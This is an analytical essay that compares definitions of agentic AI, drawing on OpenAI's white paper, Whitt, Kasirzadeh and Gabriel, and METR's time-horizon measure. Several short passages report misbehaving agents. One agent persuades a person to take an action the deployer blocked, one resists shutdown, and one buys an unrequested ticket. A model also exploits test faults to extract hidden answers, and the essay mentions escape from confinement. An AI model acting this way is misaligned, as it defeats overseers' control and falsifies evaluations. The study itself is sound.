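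In one example from Shavit and colleagues, a user who does not live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable. The deployer, the company that built the assistant around the model, could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let it buy anything. Each could have prevented the loss, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices, such as testing a system on its task and making sure somebody can always shut it down, so that after an accident people can see who fell short. They expect these practices to matter more as systems become more agentic, so they need a definition of "agentic".

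### One sentence and four components

They define agenticness as how far a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They then break this sentence into four components, each with an example:

- Goal complexity is how hard the system's goal would be for a human to achieve, and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has more of it than a text classifier that can only sort the same questions into those two subjects.
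- Environmental complexity is how complex the environments are in which the system can achieve its goal. A program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system adapts and reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances. Human customer-service staff have more of it than an automated service that follows rules, because they can deal with a request that nobody has made before.
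- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car with level 3 automation, which drives itself in certain circumstances, has more of it than a car that needs a driver all the time.

Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and systems such as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk to OpenAI's user forum, Shavit (2024) explained that a system becomes more agentic as any component of the definition increases. Neither the white paper nor the talk gives weights for the components or a procedure for scoring them.

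Scoring the four properties separately could also mislead, because separate scores don't show whether a system combines them in the same task. Suppose an assistant can prepare a complicated tax return if an accountant checks every page, and can add appointments to a calendar with no help. It does well on goal complexity because of the tax return and on independent execution because of the calendar. Yet it cannot achieve complex goals with limited supervision, which the one-sentence definition requires.

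Unlike Chan and colleagues, Shavit and colleagues do not grade goal-directedness. They assume in a footnote that one can model an agentic system as having goals, including goals that come from outside, such as following instructions. They therefore don't have to decide what "acts as if" it has a goal, but a thermostat's low rating must then come from the other components.

### How the components match the 1995 list

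Three of the four components have a partial counterpart in the 1995 list, and in each case the definition has changed.

| Component in OpenAI's scheme | Nearest property in the 1995 list | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent execution | Autonomy, for the absence of human intervention | Adds reliability and omits control over actions and internal state |
| Adaptability | Reactivity | Asks about novelty instead of timely response |
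| Goal complexity | Pro-activeness, for goal-directed behaviour | Grades difficulty and range and omits initiative |
| Environmental complexity | None | Added |
| None | Social ability | Dropped, apart from a mention of environments with several stakeholders |

When an audience member asked how agents with different owners would coordinate, Shavit acknowledged the gap in the table's last row, saying that the paper "did not go that far into multi-agent settings".

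### Independent execution and reliability

Independent execution keeps the half of the 1995 definition of autonomy that concerns human intervention. It also considers how much supervision a system needs, whereas the 1995 wording seemed to allow supervision as long as the supervisor did not intervene. The difference may be small, because OpenAI's one-sentence definition limits only "direct" supervision.

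OpenAI's scheme has no counterpart to the half of autonomy that concerns control over one's own actions. Wooldridge's agent, unlike an object, could refuse a request. Shavit and colleagues think it may be important for agents to refuse when a user intends harm, but they discuss this as a default for developers to build in, and refusing does not make a system more agentic under their scheme.

Independent execution includes reliability, which the 1995 definition of autonomy did not. In an example from Shavit's talk, someone gave a language-model agent the goal of optimising its own code. The agent created a new agent to do the work and gave it the same prompt, so the new agent did the same, and so on. The program was autonomous by the first half of the 1995 definition because nobody intervened, but it would score badly on independent execution because it never achieved its goal.

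An agent's reliability is hard to measure. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent often has to take a long sequence of correct actions, so even rare mistakes add up. If a task takes a hundred independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 37% of the time. One company that used GPT-4 to build an agent for troubleshooting cloud services tested it separately on gathering information, calculating and reasoning. Good results on all three would still not show that the agent could combine these skills in a longer task. Shavit and colleagues know of few better methods than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to those in which people will use it.

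The car example also shows that graders must choose an environment before they can grade independent execution, although environments are supposed to belong to a separate component. As Shavit explained, the driver of a level 3 car can let go of the wheel only in specific situations. The same car may therefore have a high degree of independent execution on a motorway and a low one on a farm track.

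### Adaptability and timely response

Wooldridge and Jennings wanted an agent to notice changes and respond in good time. Shavit and colleagues still use the word "react" in their definition of adaptability, but they want an agent to cope with circumstances that nobody foresaw.

A system can respond promptly without being adaptable, and vice versa. A thermostat responds promptly to every change in temperature but can't respond to any other kind of change. A clerk who takes three weeks to find a sensible answer to an unprecedented complaint is adaptable, but fails the 1995 test if the customer needed an answer the same day.

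Speed does appear elsewhere in the scheme, as Shavit and colleagues mention that the properties of a goal may include target levels of reliability, speed and safety. If the goal is to stop a fraudulent payment before it clears, a system that acts too slowly has not achieved it. Timely response, once required of every agent, is now a feature of some goals. This change seems reasonable for systems that write reports, but less so for systems that control machinery.

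Other writers of the 1990s come closer to OpenAI's meaning. Jennings listed adaptability among his optional properties, but he meant that an agent modifies its behaviour over time, which the customer-service staff in OpenAI's example do not need to do. Franklin and Graesser's optional property "flexible", which meant that an agent's actions are not scripted, better fits the contrast with a rule-based service. Russell and Norvig's dung beetle, which goes on trying to plug its nest after its ball of dung is taken away, would score very low on adaptability.

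### Goal complexity and initiative

Pro-activeness required an agent to pursue goals and take the initiative, whereas goal complexity measures how difficult the goals are. The digital assistant in the 1995 survey, which looked up travel options before its user had asked, took the initiative on a fairly easy task. The chess computer Deep Blue, which Shavit and colleagues count among the "earlier generations of agentic AI systems", had the very difficult goal of beating the world champion, but pursued it only when someone set up a game.

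Deep Blue also shows that goal complexity covers both how hard a system's goal is for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. Deep Blue's goal was about as hard as a goal can be, but its range was tiny. A household assistant that can book a table, order groceries and pay a bill has easier goals but a wider range. The white paper does not explain how to combine difficulty and range into one grade.

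Taking human difficulty as the standard also has odd results. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers without error is hard for a person but trivial for a computer, and folding a shirt, which people find easy, has been a hard problem for robots. The standard makes sense for predicting which human work a system could take over, and Shavit and colleagues discuss the displacement of workers later in the paper. It is less helpful for measuring how much like an agent a system is.

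Initiative appears in the white paper, but outside the four components. Shavit and colleagues say it is a benefit when an assistant asks its user clarifying questions at well-chosen moments. They also recommend defaults that limit initiative, such as choosing the least disruptive way to achieve the goal and assuming that users would prefer the agent not to spend their money. The assistant that bought the plane ticket took a step nobody had asked for. Preventing harm is a good reason to limit initiative, but also to grade it, since a system that acts unasked presumably needs more oversight than one that waits.

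### Environmental complexity

Russell and Norvig classified only the environments themselves, whereas OpenAI's component grades a system by the environments in which it can succeed. For example, a chess program and a beginner face the same board, but only the program gets credit for that environment because it can play well there.

The white paper gives four signs of a complex environment: it crosses domains, involves several stakeholders, requires the system to operate over a long time or involves several external tools. Only the length of time resembles anything in Russell and Norvig's classification, which separates episodic environments from those where later consequences matter. The list omits whether the system can see everything relevant and whether the environment changes while the system deliberates, both of which Russell and Norvig include.

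The component is harder to apply than the board-game example makes it look. A program that can play every board game clearly succeeds in more environments than one that can play only chess, because it can play chess too. But a program that plays only Go is hard to rank against one that plays ten children's games, since Go is a harder environment but the second program handles more environments.

Environmental complexity is not on the 1995 list, but IBM's 1996 scheme had an "agency" axis that rated a program partly by how much of its surroundings it could deal with.

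### What the definition excludes

Shavit and colleagues separate agenticness from consciousness, self-motivation and moral patienthood, which means having interests that matter morally for their own sake. They also separate it from human likeness, although they think a human-like appearance may lead people to see a system as more agentic. Some supporters of the strong notion in the 1990s had linked agency to human likeness. Agenticness does not require a body, and Shavit and colleagues consider many digital systems more agentic than most robots. They add that independent execution with physical consequences, as in a driverless car, can increase both the risks and the opportunities.

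The scheme excludes self-motivation, and Shavit and colleagues generally picture systems that pursue human-defined goals in human-determined environments, often alongside human "teammates". They contrast these with fully autonomous systems that set their own goals. The 1995 list did not require agents to set their own goals either, and Franklin and Graesser explicitly allowed a designer to supply them. An agent can take the initiative in pursuing a goal that someone else chose, so excluding self-motivation does not explain why the scheme leaves out initiative.

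In practice, receiving a goal and setting one overlap. In another of the white paper's examples, a user asks for help baking a good chocolate cake that evening. To meet that goal, the system sets several smaller ones, which are to work out the ingredients, find sellers and arrange delivery with a printed recipe.

Some of the dangers in the white paper arise from these intermediate goals. If a deployer blocks an action, the agent might email a person and persuade them to do it. An agent might try to avoid being shut down so that it can finish its task. It might also start further agents, which get their goals from a program. In all these cases a human defined the original goal, so the assumption holds, but it gives little reassurance about what happens next. Chan and colleagues' underspecification at least grades how much a system works out for itself. Shavit and colleagues mention the same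 idea when they introduce agentic systems, saying that nobody has specified their behaviour in advance, but none of their four components measures it directly.

### Overlap between the components

Under Shavit and colleagues' definition, a more general system is more agentic if everything else stays the same. Goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals a system could achieve, and the board-game program earns its higher grade for environmental complexity by succeeding in a wider range of environments. These criteria conflict with their claim that agenticness is conceptually distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities, although they write that greater generality may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in some contexts.

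Generality is not enough for a high degree of agenticness. GPT-4, for example, could discuss almost any subject but complete few real-world tasks by itself. One could cite this to defend the distinction between generality and agenticness, but it does not show that the two are separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later treated generality as a separate dimension from goal complexity.

The paper also distinguishes agenticness from performance. This conflicts with its criterion of independent execution, which includes how reliably a system achieves its goals. If a developer halves an agent's error rate and changes nothing else, the agent performs better and, under the paper's definition, is also more agentic.

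The scheme also counts some abilities twice or in unexpected places. Using several external tools is a sign of environmental complexity, but when Shavit and colleagues describe how developers raise a language model's scores, they say that web browsing helps adaptability and running code helps independent execution. They also say that step-by-step reasoning helps "strategic reasoning", which is not one of the components.

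Long time horizons are the most surprising item under environmental complexity. Chan and colleagues had treated long-term planning as a separate characteristic. Two systems could work in the same office with the same tools, one planning a month ahead and the other an hour ahead, and it seems strange to call this a difference in their environments. Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, pairs OpenAI's goal complexity with Chan and colleagues' long-term planning, on the grounds that both cover complex, long-term objectives. The pairing is natural, but Shavit and colleagues put time horizons under environmental complexity, not goal complexity. Bent also pairs independent execution with directness of impact. These two are closer, since both limit human involvement, but directness requires an effect on the world, while independent execution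 requires reliable success.

### Whether the definition needs to be exact

Shavit and colleagues anticipated such objections. In a footnote, they acknowledge that people define agents, agency and agenticness differently for different purposes, but say that many or all of their practices apply under many of these definitions.

The reply is convincing for the practices themselves. Whether software is an advanced assistant or a simple trading program, it makes sense to require a person's approval before it makes a large, irreversible payment, to keep a record of its actions, and to be able to stop it. None of the white paper's seven practices takes effect at a particular score, and most of its advice would still apply if the four components were different.

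The reply is weaker if the practices are meant to have legal force. Shavit suggested in his talk that they could become part of regulation, insurance contracts or the standards that courts use to judge negligence. A regulation has to specify which systems it covers, and overlapping components without scores cannot do that. Two firms could honestly disagree about whether their products were agentic enough to fall under the rule.

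If a deployer makes an agent wait for approval before every purchase, the agent works under closer supervision, but its grade may not change. The definition concerns what a system "can" achieve with limited supervision, and the approval step does not reduce that ability. On this reading, the agent is as agentic as before, even though it is safer. Someone who wanted to know how much freedom a product has in daily use would need a different measure.

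### Whitt: capability and authorisation

OpenAI repeated its definition in *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), a call for grant applications. The call offered between $10,000 and $100,000 for work on the effects of agentic systems and ways to make them safe, with a deadline in January 2024. In slides from February 2024, Whitt (2024) accepted the definition as a measure of capability and added "agentiality", a measure of relationship.

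*Rise of the KnowMeBots* (Whitt, 2025), a law journal article, argues that an agent, in the ordinary and legal sense, makes decisions and takes actions, and does so on behalf of someone else. OpenAI's components cover the first part, which Whitt calls "agenticity". The second part, "agentiality", is the degree to which a system has legal, formal or ethical authority to represent a person. Whitt objects that OpenAI's white paper does not directly address this kind of authorisation. An extremely capable assistant could still be what the security writer Bruce Schneier calls a double agent, which appears to work for its user while serving the company that made it.

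Shavit and colleagues do discuss related questions in the white paper, such as whether users should delegate purchasing authority, when an agent should ask for approval, and how an identifier could link an agent to the person it acts for. They also define "user-alignment" as a system's tendency to follow the goals its user specifies, and Whitt grants that this looks like a reasonable definition of agentiality within OpenAI's framework. But an assistant can follow its user's instructions perfectly and still lack authority, as when it signs a contract that the user had no right to let it sign.

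Whitt's own term, agentiality, also combines properties that can occur separately. Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, describe it both as authorisation and as a progression towards greater care, fidelity and loyalty to the user. A person can click "accept" to authorise an assistant that favours its maker's shop, while a loyal assistant may have no authority to sign anything. A regulator would probably want to check authorisation and loyalty separately.

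Whitt argues that the two dimensions should rise together. The more a system can do, the more it needs to represent its user properly, and the stronger its relationship with the user, the more actions it may legitimately take. This makes agentiality a condition on the use of capability. The 1995 list did not include such a condition, but IBM's definition of agency from the same decade included authority. Whitt traces the idea of software that acts for a user to 1988, when the internet pioneers Bob Kahn and Vint Cerf proposed "Knowbots", programs that would exchange messages and move between systems to carry out their users' wishes.

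Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* raises a broader objection, drawn from anthropology and sociology, to the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. They find this assumption in decades of AI research. Whitt's proposal partly addresses the objection, since authority and loyalty exist only between a system and somebody else.

The distinction's influence on policy is harder to judge. Bent warns that people in public policy have already cited the distinction and gives Reisman and Whitt's article as the example. Because Whitt co-wrote that article, it is not evidence that anyone independent has adopted the idea.

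### OpenAI's definitions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI still uses the word "agentic". In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was co-founding an Agentic AI Foundation and wrote of "agentic AI systems" moving into real-world production. However, its customer guides define agents without the four components.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It excludes simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers because they do not use a language model to control how a task proceeds. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a tutorial that was current in autumn 2026, requires an agent to have instructions, guardrails and access to tools for taking action on the user's behalf. If a system only answers questions, it says, "you can't really call it an agent". By contrast, the white paper's example of greater goal complexity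 was a system that answered questions about programming and law.

In 2023 OpenAI saw no clear line between agents and other systems, but it now draws one for its customers. The two positions are compatible if the line is only a convenience, and the tutorial still distinguishes simple agents with a few tools from complex systems that coordinate several agents. The purpose has also changed. An engineer deciding what to build needs to know whether a chatbot would be enough, and four ungraded scales would not help much with that.

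Parts of the 2023 scheme remain in OpenAI's later publications, in ordinary language. *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* (2025) describes systems that act independently within guardrails set by humans and adapt in the middle of a task, which corresponds to independent execution and adaptability. It also says an agent should correct its own actions "proactively" and hand control back to the user if it fails. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) emphasises how long agents work, operating independently for minutes or hours on delegated tasks. The white paper had placed time under environmental complexity, but it has become one of the main things that distinguish an agent from a chatbot.

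## Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025 and 2026: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality

None of OpenAI's four components measures how much a system can change the world. A program that plays board games and one that runs a power station could both cope well with complex environments, but only the second can cause a blackout. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treated this effect as a separate dimension, "efficacy", alongside autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, wanted to help regulators and developers match their safeguards to the kind of agent they are dealing with. They present the four grades side by side as an "agentic profile" rather than adding them together.

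The preprint appeared in April 2025, and *Nature* published a later version, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, on 12 August 2026. The new abstract, as reproduced on the website The Living Library, keeps the four dimensions, their gradations and the profiles. Its claim about their use is a little stronger, since the profiles now provide "guidance for effective AI governance", whereas the 2025 framework gave people an "opportunity to develop governance approaches". The levels, matrix and profiles below are from the preprint.

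### Seven definitions and what they share

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel began by comparing seven published definitions of an agent. Three come from the 1990s: Russell and Norvig's, Franklin and Graesser's, and Wooldridge's (1999). The other four, from 2023 and 2024, include a sentence from OpenAI's white paper and a description of "generative agents", simulated characters who cook breakfast, go to work and plan the next day.

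The 1995 list is not among the seven. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote Wooldridge's 1999 definition of agents in general, which even a thermostat satisfies. They do not quote the same chapter's requirements for an intelligent agent, which include reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability, all properties from the 1995 list. They also quote an introductory sentence from OpenAI's white paper about acting towards goals over an extended period, rather than the sentence that contains its four components.

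Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find autonomy, efficacy and goals in all seven definitions. This takes a generous reading of Russell and Norvig's definition. They cite its mention of acting as evidence of both autonomy and goals, and its mention of perceiving as evidence of efficacy. Even the definitions that clearly mention goals show only that agents have them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add the argument that what matters is how complex those goals are.

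Of the four dimensions, generality has the least support in the definitions, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that not every definition mentions it explicitly. They include it partly because researchers have long been interested in how general AI systems are. By that standard, they could also have included social ability. One of the seven definitions describes simulated characters that "notice each other, and initiate conversations", and another mentions several agents working together. The comparison of definitions therefore informed the choice of dimensions but did not fully determine it.

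Autonomy, goal complexity and generality each have six levels:

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal, so not an agent | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task, with direct oversight of the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over at any time | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
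| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that require different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Many subgoals to balance and put in order, some of them hard in themselves | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | All tasks without oversight | All of the above, plus generating its own goals without limit and interpreting underspecified objectives | Every human cognitive task |

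Efficacy also runs from 0 to 5, but its grades come from a matrix.

### Autonomy on a driving scale

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The control usually comes from a person or group, the principal, but it can come from another AI system. Their definition keeps the half of the 1995 definition that rules out direct intervention. It partly keeps the other half, which requires agents to have control over their own actions and internal state. They expect an autonomous agent to determine its sequence of actions as well as carry it out, but they do not ask whether it can refuse a request.

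Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for driverless cars, but changed level 3. On the original scale, a level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 agent does most tasks alone and relies on its principal for critical decisions. Their version suits office work better than driving, because an agent doing office work can stop and wait for an answer.

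The word "all" in the upper levels is harder to transfer from driving to AI agents. Driving is a bounded activity, so a car can be judged on whether it does all of it, but a general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of tasks. Even "most tasks" could mean most of what its user wants today or most of what anyone might ask. Counting tasks also makes the grade depend on breadth, which is supposed to belong to generality.

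Two careful graders might easily disagree about which level to give AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it level 3, because it chooses and plays its moves without oversight but people start and end the games and deal with technical problems. One could also argue for level 1, since it automates a single task, or for level 4, since it does everything itself in certain circumstances, namely during a game.

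The grade is meant to determine how closely people watch a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough at level 1, whereas a level 4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. At level 5 the principal loses control, so they do not regard it as desirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited. How worrying a high autonomy grade is therefore depends on the efficacy grade.

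### Efficacy and its matrix

Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not consider something an agent if it cannot influence any environment. Among agents, they want efficacy to distinguish, for example, a program that recommends trades from one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars.

The grade depends partly on how much the agent can change. A minor impact is usually local, temporary and limited in scope. An intermediate impact is substantial and lasting, and a comprehensive one approaches full control of the environment. The grade also depends on how much the environment matters to human life and well-being, for which there are three types:

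- A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and people can often reset it.
- In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do.
- In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects without human mediation, and the results may be irreversible.

The matrix combines the two:

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
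|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Minor | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no formula, but a simple sum reproduces the whole grid. Let *i* be the rank of the impact, from 0 for observation only to 3 for comprehensive, and let *e* be the rank of the environment, from 0 for simulated to 2 for physical. Then

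*E* = *i* + *e* if *i* > 0, and *E* = 0 if *i* = 0.

A program with comprehensive control of a simulated world (3 + 0 = 3) and a robot with a minor impact on physical objects (1 + 2 = 3) both get E.3. The factory robot that Chan and colleagues discussed would probably get E.3 too, because the impact rank, unlike their scheme, takes account of the robot's confinement.

Adding the ranks is a questionable way to weight impact by importance. It means that moving an agent from a simulation to the physical world always raises the grade by two, however much or little the agent can do. If the grade is supposed to track risk, the move should matter much more for a powerful agent than for a weak one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as heuristics, accept that the weightings may need adjusting, and suggest speed, scale and reversibility as possible additions.

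Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 an efficacy grade of E.2 because it influences people's thinking but cannot act online or in the physical world by itself. They do not mention how many people use it when explaining the grade, although they observe elsewhere that building agents into services with hundreds of millions of users leads to "dramatic spikes in efficacy".

Unlike OpenAI's definition, the matrix accounts for human approval as a safeguard. If a deployer requires a person to approve every purchase an agent makes, the purchases pass through a human intermediary, so the agent belongs in the mediated column and may get a lower grade.

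Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest a way to measure impact more exactly. "Empowerment", which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the most information that an agent's actions could convey to its own later sensory input:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′).

Here *A* is the action, *S*′ is the later input, *I* is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent with four possible moves, each leading to a different input, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, while an agent whose actions make no difference to what it senses has 0 bits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1, with boundaries at 0.33 and 0.67 between minor, intermediate and comprehensive impact. Empowerment in bits can exceed 1, so someone would first have to choose a maximum to divide by.

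Another problem is that empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can bring about and tell apart, not how important they are. An agent with one switch that opens a dam has at most one bit of empowerment, while an agent that can set and see the colour of every pixel on a screen has millions.

### Software that acts through the internet

The three environment types leave out much of what present-day software agents do. If an agent sells shares or deletes a company's database without anyone approving the action first, the environment is not simulated, because real people lose money or data. It is not mediated, because no person stands between the agent and the effect. It is also not physical in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense, which requires tangible objects in material spaces. Their own example, a program that executes trades worth millions of dollars, fits no column in the matrix.

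This omission affects their profile of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet equipped with tools that let it control a browser and send requests to other programs. They give it E.3 because, they say, it acts "primarily via a mediated environment" but can shape the world more directly through those requests. The matrix has no way to combine mediated and more direct action. A request from one program to another involves no human intermediary, so the more an agent uses its tools, the less accurately the mediated column describes it.

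Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that environments differ in whether changes persist, whether actions can be reversed, and how they affect others. By those criteria, many online actions belong with physical ones, since a bank transfer can be harder to undo than moving a chair. If Claude's impact is intermediate and its environment is ranked with physical ones, its grade rises to E.4, the same as a driverless car's.

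A fourth column for unmediated digital action would be an obvious fix, but it would be hard to rank because it would cover both editing a private draft and operating a bank's payment system. Grading persistence, reversibility and consequences directly might work better than inferring them from what the environment is made of.

The low grades in the simulated column are right only if the agent stays inside the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention in a footnote that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping this kind of confinement. If an agent did escape, its low efficacy grade would understate its ability to affect the real world.

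### Goal complexity and the game of Go

OpenAI's goal complexity combined how hard a goal is for a human with how wide a range of goals a system can achieve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel move range to generality, which removes one overlap and leaves goal complexity to cover mainly the structure of a goal. They compare this structure to a maze, which becomes more complex with more steps to the exit, more choices at each junction, or actions that the agent must perform in parallel. Trade-offs also make a goal more complex, as when a search drone must cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Constraints do too, so "achieve X without letting Y happen" is more complex than "achieve X".

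Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw on hierarchical planning, in which a system divides a broad goal into subgoals and those into actions it can carry out directly. The middle levels of their scale follow this idea. At level 2 the agent has one goal and a complicated route to it, and at level 3 it can break a goal into parts.

The footnotes reintroduce difficulty by linking most of the levels to computational complexity classes. Level 1 goals typically correspond to problems in P, which an algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. Levels 3 and 4 often correspond to NP, where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time but may not be able to find one that quickly. Level 5 goes beyond these classes, for example to undecidable problems.

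The classes do not fit the levels well. Every problem in P is also in NP, so being in NP does not show that a problem is hard. Levels 3 and 4 share a class, so the class does not distinguish them. No algorithm solves an undecidable problem in every case, so no agent that runs on a computer can either, whatever its level.

AlphaGo is the clearest counterexample. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it level 2 for goal complexity because it has a single goal, maximising its probability of winning, and reaches it through a complex sequence of actions. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with size, so they apply only to Go generalised to boards of any size, not to the 19-by-19 game alone. The generalised game is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and that most theorists believe to be larger. By the footnotes' standard, Go should therefore rank at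 least as high as the goals at levels 3 and 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention that the game has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe, and they cite superhuman play at Go as something that goal complexity makes possible.

The structure of a goal depends on how one describes it. Waymo's driverless car gets level 4 because it pursues safe arrival while managing route planning, obstacle avoidance and traffic rules. A Go player also has to surround territory, keep groups of stones alive and decide which threat to answer first, so if "safe arrival" has subgoals, "winning" seems to have them too. This weakens one possible defence of the low grade, which is that the levels concern structure and winning at Go is a single goal, however hard it is. On that defence, the footnotes would be a mistake but the levels could stand.

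The level 3 grade for ChatGPT-3.5 is harder to defend. That level requires an agent to break a complex goal into subgoals, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the model lacks the "thinking" or "reasoning" needed to break down sufficiently complex requests. They assign the grade because the model responds sensibly to a range of complicated requests, which sounds more like generality.

Level 5 combines abilities that need not occur together. Chan and colleagues treated underspecification as a separate characteristic that any system can have to some degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention it only at the top of their scale, beside the unlimited generation of new goals. An assistant that can plan a holiday from a one-line request already interprets an underspecified objective, without needing to invent goals of its own.

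Despite these problems, the dimension is clearly useful for oversight. A developer can test a program that summarises documents by comparing its summaries with human ones. It is much harder to check an agent that makes long-term plans or trades one value against another, because people may not be able to tell whether it did well.

### Task length as a proxy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest a more concrete measure of goal complexity, the length of the tasks a system can reliably perform, compared with typical human effort. They cite Kwa and colleagues (2025), who proposed such a measure, the "time horizon", in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Human experts attempt a set of tasks, and researchers record how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. One way to write the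 curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the agent has an even chance. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is shorter. If β is 1, for example, a 50% horizon of four hours means an 80% horizon of one hour.

Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

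METR, the research organisation where the measure originated, keeps a running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. According to METR, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, though it is commonly misunderstood as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The horizon therefore belongs with goal complexity rather than autonomy. METR also requires a task to be a coherent whole, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new problem can count as one long task. This requirement fits the idea of a goal whose parts depend on one another.

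In 2026 the best models began to exceed what METR's tasks could measure. In January METR (2026) had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a human eight hours or more. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its abilities. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Above that point, a difference between two models' horizons may be weak evidence of which can handle the more complex goal.

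The human times are also uncertain. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, instead found horizons 28% to 47% higher when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The rate of progress is therefore better established than any one model's horizon, which is what a grader would need.

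Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A system that looks up the expected answer has done a shorter task than the one it was set, so counting the result as a success would overstate the complexity of the goal it achieved.

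A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee in the real world. Even within software, success depends on more than task length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

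Results from everyday work show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success on the company's own research tasks, for those that take a human two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that METR's chart badly overstates the length of task an agent can manage in practice. OpenAI's and METR's tasks differ, so the comparison is not exact, but METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work.

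*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One open-ended task required models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Such work is close to the underspecified objectives at level 5 of goal complexity, and its difficulty depends on more than how long it takes a human.

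The proxy has two further limits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to know what a system can "reliably" perform, and a 50% chance of success is not reliable. Human time also cannot measure a goal that humans do not reach. A game of Go lasts a few hours, but no amount of time would let an ordinary expert play as well as AlphaGo.

### Generality

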